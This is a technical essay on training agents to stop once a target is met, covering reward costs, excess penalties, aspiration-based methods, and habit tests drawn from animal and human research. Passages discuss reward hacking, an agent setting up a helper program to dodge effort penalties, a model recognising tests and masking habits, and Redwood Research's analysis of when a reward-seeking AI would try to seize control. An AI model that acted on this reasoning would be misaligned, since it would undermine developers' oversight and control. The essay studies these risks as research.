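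The designer has to penalize gathering rather than time. A penalty on every step is the same whether the agent gathers or waits, so both still earn the same total reward. A per-step penalty helps only if the agent can end the episode, as a language model can by ending its response. Even then, it can discourage useful work. If a second check of an answer raises the expected reward by 0.05 points but adds a larger penalty, the model will learn to skip the check.

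Any positive penalty for gathering makes stopping the best choice, but a very small one may take too long to change a habit. For example, an agent with a preference gap of 3 when it holds three units gathers about 95 per cent of the time in that situation. If each situation has its own parameters and the agent learns by plain policy gradient with a learning rate of 0.1, the gap changes by an average of $-0.2\,c\,p(1-p)$ per visit, where $c$ is the penalty and $p$ is the probability of gathering. The agent needs about 13,000 visits to fall to gathering half the time with a penalty of 0.01, and about 1,300 with a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer found a similar difference between what is best and what an agent learns. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored the task in every run, but a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3 of 20.

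An entropy bonus also weakens the effect of a small cost. With a bonus of weight $\beta$ and a cost $c$, the best preference gap at three units is $-c/\beta$. If $\beta$ and $c$ are both 0.01, the best policy still gathers 27 per cent of the time at each step, or 1.9 extra units over seven steps. Raising the cost to 0.05 cuts this to about 0.05 units. The cost therefore needs to be several times the weight of the bonus.

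Group normalisation can make a tiny penalty very effective. Suppose the designer gives 1 point for reaching three units and subtracts 0.001 per unit, and four episodes gather 3, 4, 6 and 10 units. Their rewards differ by less than a hundredth of a point, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are about 1.03, 0.65, −0.09 and −1.59. If one episode had failed, it would have accounted for most of the standard deviation, and successful episodes with three and ten units would have received advantages of 0.583 and 0.567. The penalty therefore discourages further collecting mostly once the agent has mastered the task, when a capped reward alone would provide no training signal.

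A cost is much harder to set when extra units are worth having as insurance. In the spoilage example, the agent earns 1 point if at least three units survive, so gathering three earns 0.729 on average and a fourth adds 0.2187. For three to be the best number, the cost must satisfy two conditions:

$$c > 0.2187 \quad \text{so that a fourth unit does not pay,}$$

$$3c < 0.729, \ \text{or}\ c < 0.243, \quad \text{so that gathering three still does.}$$

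With a penalty of 0.23, the agent earns a net 0.039 points for gathering three units, 0.028 for four and 0 for none. If the designer misjudges the penalty by 0.02, the agent will gather either four units or none.

Raising the reward for success doesn't widen the window in relative terms, because both limits grow in proportion. The window depends on the spoilage rate $s$. Its lower limit is $3s(1-s)^3$ and its upper limit is $(1-s)^3/3$, so a fixed penalty per unit can make three the best number only if $s$ is below one in nine. At the example's rate of one in ten, the window is almost closed.

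Even inside the window, the agent may not learn to gather three units. An untrained agent that gathers with probability 0.5 at each step reaches the target about 90 per cent of the time, but it gathers five units on average, and the penalty for each unit leaves it with a loss of 0.25 points per episode. Gathering at the first step lowers its expected return by 0.13, because it will probably gather enough units later anyway. Early training therefore pushes it to gather less, and it may stop gathering before it learns how much three units are worth.

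Penalizing effort also works only if the agent can't get the same thing with a smaller penalty. A capable agent that loses points for its own effort could set up another program to do the gathering, and that program's effort might not be penalized.

### Penalising excess

A penalty on excess subtracts $d$ points for each unit beyond the third and leaves the reward for the first three unchanged. In the basic task, any positive $d$, however large, makes three the best number, so the designer can choose a penalty large enough for the agent to learn quickly. At $d = 1$, the agent with the 95 per cent habit falls to 50 per cent after about 130 visits. The penalty also removes the narrow window in the spoilage example, because any $d$ above 0.2187 deters the fourth unit while three units still earn 0.729.

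Pihlakas argues that an agent should actively avoid having too much, rather than just lose interest once it has enough. He reasons from biology, where excess harms the same need the animal was trying to meet. An animal needs warmth, for example, but overheating harms it. If the designer only removes the reward for excess, the agent may still overheat, whereas a penalty gives it a reason to avoid overheating.

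The argument is convincing for needs like warmth and food. It is weaker for the gathering task, where a fourth unit may do no harm and penalizing surplus can give the agent a reason to hide it. Suppose the agent loses half a point for each unit above three that it holds at the end. An agent with five units can regain a full point by dropping two or by hiding two from the counter. If hiding is quicker, even a small time penalty makes it the better choice. Under a plain cap, the agent would gain nothing by dropping or hiding units.

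The designer can avoid this by penalizing the agent for gathering while it already holds three, and not reversing the penalty if it drops a unit. An agent that has five then has no reason to shed or hide any. But it also has no reason to correct a surplus that matters, such as too much heat. The better choice depends on whether the designer objects to the gathering or to the surplus.

A large penalty can also make a careful agent stop short of the cap. Suppose one grab in ten picks up two units instead of one. When the agent has two units, another grab earns 1 point but has a 10 per cent chance of adding an excess unit, so it raises the expected score only if the penalty $d$ satisfies $0.1d < 1$. If $d$ is above 10 points, the agent does better to stop at two.

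A penalty also does not guarantee that the agent learns to stop. In Pihlakas and Kuriakose's experiments, language models sometimes kept consuming even when the penalties were hundreds of times larger than the reward.

### Training with varied targets and starts past the target

An agent trained only on a target of three can do well under a cost or a penalty by learning a rule that doesn't generalise, such as always gathering three units. The designer can vary the target, show it to the agent, and start some episodes with the agent already holding more than it needs, so that the agent experiences having enough in many different situations.

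The agent learns little from this experience without a penalty. The table gives the points an agent earns in ten steps by following each of three rules, both under a plain cap and with an added penalty of 0.1 points per unit. In the last row, the agent starts with five units, so it has no reward left to earn.

| Situation | Gather up to the displayed target | Gather three units whatever the target | Gather at every step |
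|---|---|---|---|
| Target three, cap only | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Target three, with cost | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Target five, cap only | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Target five, with cost | 4.5 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Target three, starts with five, cap only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target three, starts with five, with cost | 0 | −0.3 | −1.0 |

Varying the target rules out the habit of gathering exactly three, and the penalty rules out gathering at every step. Both are needed to favour the rule the designer wants.

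Starting training episodes past the target is still somewhat useful when the reward is only capped. The value network can correct bad estimates for situations with four or five units, and a KL penalty can keep the agent close to its initial behaviour in those situations. If the initial model tended to stop, this may be enough to make the agent stop.

The agent can still fail in situations unlike any of the variations. For example, a designer who varies the target from two to six and the starting number from zero to eight has not taught the agent what to do when units arrive in boxes of ten.

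### Aiming for the target instead of maximising

The methods so far still train an agent to maximize reward, but arrange the reward so that stopping earns the most. Aspiration-based methods change the agent's decision rule. The designer sets a value, the *aspiration*, and the agent chooses actions so that its expected total equals that value. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer contrast this with a satisficer, which would accept the maximum just as readily.

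Hitting the right average is not enough, since a gamble between ten units and none can also average three. In an example from Heitzig and colleagues, an agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm is meant to avoid such extremes by taking intermediate actions and updating the aspiration as it goes.

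It assumes that the agent has a correct model of its world, in which episodes are finite and never return to an earlier state. From this model, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected total it can still get from each situation and after each action. At each step, it then does the following:

1. It gives every available action an aspiration of its own. This is the current aspiration if the action's range contains it, and otherwise the nearest end of that range.
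2. It picks one action whose aspiration, $E_-$, is at or below the current aspiration $E$, and one whose aspiration, $E_+$, is at or above it.
3. It calculates the probability of taking the higher one, $p = (E - E_-)/(E_+ - E_-)$, so that the average comes out at $E$. If both aspirations equal $E$, any probability will do.
4. It draws one of the two actions with these probabilities.
5. It takes the action and observes the new situation.
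6. It sets the new aspiration at the same relative position in the new situation's range as the chosen action's aspiration had in that action's range.

In the gathering task, suppose the total is the number of units gathered and the aspiration is three. At the start, gathering can lead to a total of one to ten units, and waiting to a total of zero to nine. Both ranges contain three, so the agent may do either. Three lies two ninths of the way from one to ten, so if the agent gathers, its new aspiration lies two ninths of the way along the new situation's range. That range is zero to nine, so the agent now aims for two more units.

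If the agent gathers three units in the first three steps, its aspiration is then zero, with seven steps left. Gathering would add at least one unit, so the aspiration for gathering is 1, while the aspiration for waiting is 0. The formula in step 3 gives gathering a probability of $(0-0)/(1-0) = 0$, so the agent waits. The same calculation applies at every later step. Even though gathering carries no penalty, the agent stops because a fourth unit would take it off target.

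This method works only if the total counts units. If the designer uses the capped reward as the total, both actions have a range from zero to zero once the agent holds three units, and the algorithm can choose either. So a designer who switches to this method has to remove the cap.

Heitzig and colleagues prove that the algorithm achieves the aspiration on average whenever the starting aspiration is feasible. But when the agent's actions can fail, a single run can still miss the aspiration. Suppose the aspiration is one unit, the agent has two steps, and each grab has a one in ten chance of failing. The algorithm makes the agent grab at the first step, which gives 0.9 units on average, and then sets the remaining aspiration at 0.1 whether or not the grab succeeded. As a result, the agent will sometimes take a second unit after a successful grab and will usually not try again after a failed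 one.

### Learning to aim for a target

In Dumas and Heitzig (2023), in *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, the agent learns its estimates from experience instead of calculating them from a model. One version of the method subtracts the reward the agent has actually received:

$$\aleph_{t+1} = (\aleph_t - r_{t+1})/\gamma,$$

where $\aleph_t$ (aleph) is the aspiration at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Dumas and Heitzig call this a *hard update*. In the two-step example without discounting, an agent that succeeds at the first grab now aims for zero and waits, while one that fails still aims for one and tries again.

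| Update | No units | One unit | Two units | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling, as in step 6 | 9% | 82% | 9% | 1.00 |
| Hard update | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0.99 |

The hard update misses the average slightly but stops the agent once it has its unit, which is the better result for a designer who wants to prevent excess.

The hard update can also miss the average by a lot, because it may leave the agent with an aspiration it can't achieve. In an example from Dumas and Heitzig, an agent aims for 10. One outcome of its first action gives it 15, leaving an aspiration of −5 that it can't achieve, and the other lets it reach exactly 10, so its average is 12.5. Dumas and Heitzig therefore developed a learning version of the rescaling method, which keeps the aspiration feasible.

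The methods showed promise in bandit experiments but fell short in more complex tasks, including a boat race and an empty grid. The hard update gave more stable results than rescaling. Rescaling needs accurate value estimates, whereas ordinary Q-learning only has to rank the actions correctly. Early in training the estimates were too low, so every action seemed to fall short of the aspiration. The agent then chose the actions with the highest estimates and could get stuck in that behaviour. An agent using the hard update may recover, because once it has collected more reward than it aimed for, its aspiration turns negative and it can stop collecting.

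Dumas and Heitzig also tried having the agent aim for a point a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the way from its worst action to its best at every step. This was simpler to learn but hard to control. In one small example, the return was $20\lambda^2$, so an agent with $\lambda = 1/2$ earned only a quarter of the maximum.

A later version learns a lower and an upper estimate separately and chooses between them at run time, so the designer can change the aspiration without retraining and may not need to train on many targets. But rescaling did badly again when the estimates were still too low after 100,000 steps, and it needed about a million steps to match the hard update. The project was a two-month internship, so these results are better evidence of where the difficulties are than of how well a mature method would work.

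### Several targets at once

A single aspiration still lets the agent reach three units in a destructive or wasteful way. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the planning method to several quantities, for which the designer specifies a set of acceptable averages. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. For the gathering agent, the set could require close to three units and limit the agent's energy use.

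With several quantities, the range of possible totals is a region with many corners. The method approximates this region with a simpler shape whose corners are the results of a few reference policies. At each step, it moves and shrinks the acceptable set so that the agent can still reach it. If the original acceptable set overlaps the region, the method guarantees that the averages end up inside that set.

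Many policies can achieve the same averages, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom to make the agent safer. The agent could favour actions close to a default policy learned from people, or avoid situations from which a malfunction could make the world very unpredictable. They suggest using these measures to weight a random choice rather than maximising or minimising any of them, since that could bring back the problems the method is meant to avoid.

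The guarantee requires a model of the environment that is complete and simple enough to calculate with. Dima and colleagues note that an agent could instead learn the reference policies by reinforcement learning, and they report encouraging preliminary results for a single quantity. Until that works reliably, the method is much better suited to a gathering task than to a language model.

### Agents that stop searching

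Some methods described as satisficing make an agent stop looking for better actions once it has found one that is good enough. This does not make it stop acting. Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, propose RS², a rule for deciding how much a Q-learning agent should explore. The designer sets a target return, $\aleph_G$, and the program compares it with the agent's average return over the last 100 episodes, $V_G$. The level that an action must reach in situation $s$ is

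$$\aleph(s) = \beta\,\aleph_G + (1-\beta)\max_a Q(s,a), \qquad \beta = \frac{\aleph_G - V_G}{\aleph_G},$$

with $\beta$ kept between 0 and 1. While the agent falls well short of the target, the level is high, so it explores widely. Once it reaches the target, $\beta$ is zero and the agent settles on the actions it already values most.

Tsuboya and colleagues tested RS² on balancing a pole, with a target of 195 points out of 200, and on finding a reward in one of 49 end states. In both tasks it learned faster than a standard DQN agent, with or without a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations. These results are about learning speed. In the gathering task, if an agent's first successful policy gathered ten units, the agent would reach its target of 3 points and lose its reason to look for a policy that gathers fewer.

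The simpler rule behind RS² can even strengthen such a habit. As Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, define it, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

$$I_i = \rho_i(\bar r_i - S),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of past trials in which it took action $i$, $\bar r_i$ is that action's average reward and $S$ is the target. Suppose two actions both average 1 point, the target is 0.8, and the agent has taken one of them seven times and the other three times. Their scores are 0.14 and 0.06, so it takes the more familiar action again, which raises that action's share further. Two actions that satisfy the target equally well are therefore no longer tied, and the agent's past behaviour decides between them.

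If no action meets the target, the rule has the opposite effect. Every action has a negative score, and the less familiar ones score higher. Suppose the target is 1 and two actions average 0.9 and 0.5. The agent ends up taking the worse one about one time in six and never stops switching. Shinriki and colleagues simulated 1,000 tasks with eight actions each and a target of 1.0, which was at least as high as any action's true average. The agent's losses compared with always taking the best action kept growing at a steady rate. When they let the program lower the target based on the results so far, the losses were much smaller, although they have no proof that this always works.

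An agent that searches until it is satisfied may search forever if it cannot reach its target. Similarly, the aspiration-based planner's guarantee holds only for feasible targets.

### Satisfying an AI's preferences after training

Two proposals that Redwood Research published in 2026 leave the training reward unchanged and change what the AI is offered when people use it. Both concern AIs that have come to want reward or a high score for its own sake. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares this desire to hunger, which may lead a person to steal food but is harmless in someone who has enough to eat. If an AI wants a high score, developers can give it one, and it then has no reason to cheat.

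Promising the full reward in advance amounts to reaching the cap before the task begins. If a reward-seeking gathering agent is told it will get all 3 points whatever it does, every action earns the same reward from the first step. The reward then gives it no reason to gather a fourth unit, or even the first. The proposal therefore depends on the agent having another motive, such as a wish to be helpful, that decides what it does.

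Redwood Research argues that developers should grant a preference only if doing so takes few resources, and only as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. Granting it must not make the AI noticeably less useful or more ambitious in harmful ways. The best case for this approach is an AI that mostly wants to help and can't yet overpower its developers, but whose drive to score well makes its work sloppy. Developers should still rely mainly on preventing such unintended motives.

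To find out what would satisfy the AI, developers would offer it a choice between two options on real tasks. One is a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. The other is a 99 per cent chance of the outcome it most wants among those developers can easily provide, and a 1 per cent chance of a neutral outcome, such as no payment. They would adjust the payment until the AI was indifferent between the two options. If the neutral outcome is worth 0 to the AI and the favoured outcome is worth 1, the payment is then worth 0.99.

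An AI that only has cheap preferences should then try to seize control only if its chance of success is greater than

$$0.99 \times \text{its confidence that the developers will pay}.$$

If the AI fully trusts the developers, it needs a 99 per cent chance of success. If it thinks they are 50 per cent likely to deliver the reward, a chance of slightly less than 50 per cent is enough. The protection also fails if the AI overestimates its own chances or has other preferences that are hard to satisfy. Satisfying the easy ones could then leave the harmful ones to determine its behaviour.

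A satisfied AI may also put in less effort. If wanting reward kept it working after its code had failed the tests ten times, it may now give up sooner. Developers could train it to try harder, but Redwood Research warns that this could cause "hedonic adaptation", in which the AI comes to care so much about doing well that a reward that is easy to provide no longer satisfies it. Finding out what an AI wants may also be difficult. When a version of the proposal's procedure was tried on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having preferences of its own.

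The approach works best if a single desire explains most of the unwanted behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes creating such a desire deliberately. A spillway is a channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. Before reinforcement learning, developers would teach the model to want a good score on the current task. If flawed rewards then encouraged cheating, training would ideally strengthen this desire rather than a more dangerous one. When the model is in use, developers would tell it that it will get the maximum score whatever it does.

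For this to work, developers must be able to satisfy the desire with a statement, the model must believe them, and its motives must not change during use. Enough of its good motives must also survive training to guide it once its desire for score is satisfied. Redwood Research considers this a major uncertainty and was still running its first experiments when it published the proposal. Making score-seeking acceptable could also lead the model to cheat earlier and more often in training, or tie its new skills so closely to scoring that it uses them less once that desire is satisfied.

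Redwood Research also says that the proposal would fail for *reflexive* reward hacks, which a situation triggers automatically. For example, a model might always end a program early to get past its tests, without considering the score. Excess gathering that carries over through shared weights is such a reflex. An agent that grabs whatever unit is in view will grab the fourth one even if it believes it already has full marks.

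Redwood Research suggests training such reflexes away by using high-quality rewards on a few tasks. That should work for cheating, because an accurate reward gives cheating a lower score. It won't remove the habit of gathering a fourth unit, because even an accurate capped reward gives gathering it the same score as waiting. The designer would still need to subtract reward for gathering the extra unit.

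## Testing whether the agent stops because the target is met

Suppose the designer has tried one of these methods, and the gathering agent now collects three units and waits for the rest of the episode. It may have stopped because it has enough, or it may be following the clock, counting its own grabs or failing to reach a fourth unit. The agent earns 3 points in every case, so the designer needs an experiment that changes one thing at a time to tell them apart. Psychologists devised such an experiment for rats more than forty years ago.

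### Outcome devaluation in rats

A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants the food that follows, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. *Outcome devaluation* tells these apart. After training, the experimenter makes the food unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. The rat is then tested in *extinction*, meaning that it can press the lever but no food arrives. If food did arrive, the rat could taste it and learn during the test that pressing is no longer worthwhile.

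In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. Some rats then acquired an aversion to the earned food, and a control group acquired one to the free food. In both experiments, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less in extinction than the control group. Later tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference.

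Adams reported in 1982 that after moderate training, rats press less for a food they no longer want, but after extensive training they keep pressing. Researchers call behaviour that persists a *habit* and behaviour that adjusts *goal-directed*.

The number of presses may not be what causes habits. Dickinson later argued that habits form when an animal stops experiencing a link between how much it does and how much reward it gets, as happens once it presses at a steady rate. In support, he noted that even brief training produces habits if pressing faster brings little extra food. In the gathering task, the link disappears completely at the third unit, since the agent earns the same whether it then gathers seven more units or none.

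An animal may also need to learn that being full changes what food is worth. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes an earlier experiment in which rats performed two actions in a fixed order to get a pellet. When the rats were full, they did less of the second action but no less of the first. They did less of the first only after they had eaten the pellets while full.

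Balleine and colleagues found the same pattern with illness in their own experiments. They rewarded 16 thirsty rats with sugar solution in a single session, then made half of them ill immediately and the other half six hours later. The next day, the rats that had fallen ill immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first just as much. In a further experiment, tasting the sugar solution again after the illness reduced the first action too.

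*Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that, after longer training, a similar amount of experience with the food while not hungry no longer reduced the rats' lever pressing. This was because the rats had eaten so many pellets while hungry, not because they had pressed the lever so often. More experience with the pellets while not hungry did reduce pressing.

An agent that starts an episode with three units, already enough to meet the target, and gathers more may have a strong habit, or it may never have started with enough during training. A designer can compare it with an agent whose training included such starts. If both keep gathering, lack of experience alone does not explain the behaviour.

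### Stored values and planning

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explained both results by proposing that the brain has two ways of valuing an action. One is planning, in which the rat works out that pressing the lever delivers a pellet, that going to the food tray then lets it eat the pellet, and that eating is worth, say, 1. If the pellet becomes worthless, the same calculation immediately gives pressing a value of 0.

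The other way is to store a single number for each action. After training, pressing has a stored value of 1, with no record of which food produced it. Only new experience can change that value, and a test in extinction provides no experience of the devalued food. A rat that relies on stored values will therefore keep pressing.

Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain uses either planning or stored values, whichever gives the more certain estimate. In their simulations, planning is more certain early in training, because every experience immediately improves the whole plan, whereas stored values improve one step at a time. With long training, the stored value becomes more certain for pressing, because each step of planning adds error and pressing is two steps from the food. Going to the tray is only one step away, so planning stays in control there. This agrees with experiments in which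 overtrained rats stop visiting the tray but keep pressing, though Daw and colleagues consider that evidence less persuasive. In the simulations, planning also stays in control when two actions lead to two different foods, as it does in real rats.

Studies of brain damage support the idea of two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum still adjust to devaluation after long training. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation.

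A policy trained with PPO or GRPO resembles an agent that relies on stored preferences, because it maps situations to actions without working out their consequences. It can still stop at three units if it sees the count and training has taught it to wait there, so stopping is not evidence of planning. The designer can test for planning by changing something that training never varied, for example by announcing that the units are now worthless. An agent that plans and understands the announcement can adjust at once, while one that relies on stored preferences will keep collecting units as before.

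### Habits in people are hard to produce

The effect of long training has been difficult to reproduce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 2 training trials for each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the other wrist. Longer training made no significant difference to how well people adjusted.

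Two of the five experiments repeated a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, which had 31 participants and was then the only successful human study. In one repetition, 51 people pressed keys for M&Ms or popcorn, then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. Those trained for one day had pressed about 2,100 times on average, and those trained for three days about 11,400 times. Both groups reduced their pressing for the snack they had just eaten by the same amount.

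De Wit and colleagues point out that people made some responses for unwanted outcomes in every experiment, so habits may have formed without growing measurably stronger. They also warn that the test measures the balance between habit and deliberate control, so the number of responses doesn't show whether a person who keeps responding has a strong habit or weak control.

*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (Gera, Barak and Schonberg, 2023) describes an experiment with what amounts to a capped reward. For several days, 133 people could dig for gold in a phone app whenever they liked, and the experimenters exchanged the gold for money. Each visit cost 1 unit of gold and had about a one in three chance of finding 15. On one day, after the fifth visit, the app displayed a message that the warehouse was full until the next day. Further visits then earned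 nothing and still had a small cost.

This happened on day three for one group and on day ten for two others. One of the day-ten groups had also seen extra messages about a half-full warehouse in the first week. The table gives the results of the statistical model as the number of visits by a typical participant after the day's message.

| Group | Day before, warehouse half full | Warehouse full | Fall |
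|---|---|---|---|
| Short training | 43 | 5 | 88% |
| Long training | 30 | 7 | 77% |
| Long training, extra messages | 19 | 5 | 72% |

Visits fell by a smaller proportion after long training, mainly because people in the third group had been visiting less to begin with. They made about as many useless visits as those with short training. Gera and colleagues interpret the smaller fall as habit, but they acknowledge the lower starting rate and report that an index of how far each person adjusted was almost the same after short training (0.47) and long training (0.45). The evidence for a habit is therefore weaker than it looks from the percentages. A designer testing the gathering agent should likewise report both how often it gathers after the target is met and how much its rate has fallen.

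The study also complicates the two-system account. People who relied more on stored values in a separate task adjusted better to the full warehouse, while reliance on planning made no detectable difference. This analysis was exploratory, and keen participants may have both relied more on stored values and adjusted better.

This problem remains unsolved. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tried the other standard test, in which the rules change so that responding prevents the reward, and it did not reveal habits either. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour. The researchers had to exclude around half the participants from its first version, and nobody has yet checked its results against other habit tests or real-life habits.

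These difficulties are a reason not to assume that more training alone will make an artificial agent continue past its target. The test could also miss a habit, because people can suppress one when they know what an experiment requires. A language model that recognises a test from its wording might do the same.

### How a change in need can change behaviour at once

In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Beren Millidge asks how satiation works in an animal that relies on stored values. A person who has eaten enough stops looking for food straight away. But a policy trained for one reward is specialised for that reward, so changing the reward should not change behaviour until the policy has been retrained. Planning in the cortex could let mammals adjust without retraining, but Millidge notes that insects, which have no cortex, also stop eating when they have had enough.

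His answer is to store a separate value for each kind of reward and combine them when the agent acts:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a),$$

where $Q_i$ is the value of an action for reward $i$ and $w_i$ is that reward's current importance. Suppose gathering is worth 1 in material and nothing in rest, and waiting is worth nothing in material and 0.1 in rest. While both weights are 1, the agent gathers. When it has three units, a simple controller sets the weight on material to zero. Gathering is now worth 0 and waiting 0.1, so the agent waits without any retraining.

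This solves the puzzle only because rest has some value. If rest had none, both actions would be worth zero and would tie again. The formula also gives correct values only for the policy the agent was following when it learned them. Choosing the best action by those values improves on that policy, but doesn't always produce the best possible one.

Millidge later found work on linear reinforcement learning, in which policies themselves can be mixed in this way. A reader objected that mixing doesn't always make sense. For example, a driver at a junction may want to turn left or right, but the average of the two is to drive straight ahead. The reader suggested picking one policy at random instead. Someone else replied that the basal ganglia, a part of the brain, are thought to select one plan and suppress its close competitors.

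Another reader asked why the policy can't take hunger as an input and learn to look for food only when the stomach is empty. Millidge agrees that it could, but thinks this can't be the whole explanation. In experiments by Morrison and Berridge, animals that had always disliked very salty water pursued it as soon as they were short of salt. They had never been short of salt before, so they couldn't have learned from experience what to do. One reply was that the animals imagined the taste and how it would feel, which is a form of planning. Millidge thinks the response is too basic to need planning, and that separately stored values explain it equally well.

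For the gathering agent, the simpler suggestion is often enough, because an agent that sees its count in training can learn a different action for each count. The salt experiment suggests a stricter test, in which the agent's needs change in a way it has never experienced. An agent that passes the ordinary test may still fail this one.

### A procedure for artificial agents

An artificial agent is easier to test than a rat in one respect, because the designer can turn off learning by freezing the agent's weights. This serves the same purpose as withholding rewards from the rat during the test (extinction). A language model can still learn from its conversation when its weights are frozen, so the designer should also hide the rewards during the test.

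Consider an agent that can see its pile of units, a display of the count, the target and the step number. Besides the rules that earn full reward while gathering different amounts, several rules gather exactly three units in training for different reasons:

- the *holdings rule*: stop when the pile reaches the target
- the *display rule*: stop when the displayed count reaches the target
- the *grab rule*: stop after making as many grabs as the target
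- the *clock rule*: gather at steps one to three only

The table gives the number of units an agent gathers under each rule. The last column is for an agent that ignores everything and gathers 30 per cent of the time.

| Test | Holdings | Display | Grabs | Clock | Chance (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions, ten steps, target three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Starts with three units, display correct | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
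| Starts with none, display stuck at three | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Starts with none, display stuck at zero | 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cannot act for the first three steps | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Target raised to five | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Twenty steps | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

No single test separates all five. Starting with the target already met is the test closest to outcome devaluation, because gathering at the first step has always earned a point and now earns nothing. This test exposes the grab and clock rules. The false displays separate an agent that looks at its pile from one that reads the number on the display. If the agent can't see its pile, the display is its only evidence of how much it has gathered, so following a false one is not a fault.

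Each change needs a control, as in the experiment by Adams and Dickinson. For the test that starts with three units, the designer can start other episodes with three pieces of a material that doesn't count towards the target. An agent that gathers nothing in either case may just be reacting to an unfamiliar scene.

The designer can also let the agent stop and then take one unit away. An agent that stops because it has enough should gather one replacement and stop again. This test is fair only if the training reward was based on current holdings. If each unit could earn its point only once, the replacement would earn nothing, so the agent would do just as well by ignoring the loss.

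To test a reasoning model with the target already met, the designer can give it a correct answer, tell it that a checker has accepted the answer, and measure how much more it writes. A model that usually checks its work may do so because checking sometimes catches an error. If it keeps checking after being told the answer is correct, either it doubts what it was told or checking has become a habit.

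### Time, ability and chance

An agent may seem to stop at the target only because the episode ends. If it reaches the target at step nine of ten, it has one chance to gather more than it needs, compared with seven if it gets there at step three. The designer should count the steps at which the agent already had enough and another unit was within reach, and report how often it gathered on those steps. Longer episodes provide more such steps to measure.

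To test whether the agent stops at three units because it can't gather more, the designer can raise the target to five without moving the units. An agent that now gathers five could have gathered a fourth before. If it still gathers only three, it may be unable to reach the others, or it may have learned to gather three whatever the target. The designer can help distinguish these explanations by briefly rewarding a copy of the agent for gathering a fourth unit, then discarding the copy. If the copy succeeds on its first few tries, the original agent was already able to gather a fourth.

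Averages can hide random behaviour that the full distribution makes obvious. The agent in the last column of the table gathers three units on average in training conditions, but it gathers too few in 38 per cent of episodes and too many in 35 per cent. The policy's action probabilities can also help show whether an agent has learned to wait. If it has, it should give waiting a high probability, whereas Metoyer's satisfied agents chose almost evenly among all their actions.

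If the agent continues, it may not have registered that the target is met. If the agent has a value network, the designer can check this by comparing the network's predictions at two and three units. A fall from about 1 to about 0 shows that the value network has learned where the reward ends. If the policy keeps gathering anyway, the information is available in training but the policy doesn't act on it. The check is weaker when the policy and value networks share no weights, because the policy network may not represent the count.

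### Comparing seeds and training logs

Testing one trained agent shows what that agent does, but not whether training determined that behaviour. To find out, the designer can train several agents that differ only in their random seeds and compare their behaviour at each number of units held. Five agents might all gather with probabilities between 0.97 and 0.99 when they hold two units, but with probabilities of 0.04, 0.12, 0.61, 0.95 and 0.97 when they hold three. If the agents behave alike below the target but differ once they have met it, this indicates that training did not determine what they do after meeting it.

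Agreement among the five agents above the target is harder to interpret. They might all continue because their shared network design carries the habit over from below the target, or all stop because the program lists "wait" first. Changing the network design, the starting model or the order of the actions would show whether the agreement depends on any of them. If it does, the behaviour is predictable only while those details stay the same.

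Training logs can help to explain a result. For each step, the program should record how many units the agent held, what it did and the advantage it received. The designer can then compare, separately for steps before and after the target,

$$\Delta = \text{mean advantage of gathering} - \text{mean advantage of waiting}.$$

Before the target is met, $\Delta$ should be positive while the agent is still learning, and after the target is met it should be close to zero. The advantage of gathering is misleading on its own, because GRPO gives every action in a successful episode the same positive credit.

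For a language model, the test should compare responses to the same question, because GRPO gives more credit for a success on a hard question than on an easy one. If the model checks its work more on hard questions, checking will seem to receive extra credit even when it doesn't affect the reward.

Small incentives are also hard to detect in noisy logs. If individual advantages have a standard deviation of 1 and the log contains $n$ examples of each action, the standard error of $\Delta$ is $\sqrt{2/n}$. To detect a forgotten bonus that shifts the advantage by 0.01, the designer needs a standard error of about 0.005, which takes 80,000 examples of each action. It is easier to run the reward program on two episodes that are identical except that one includes a fourth unit, and check whether the totals match.

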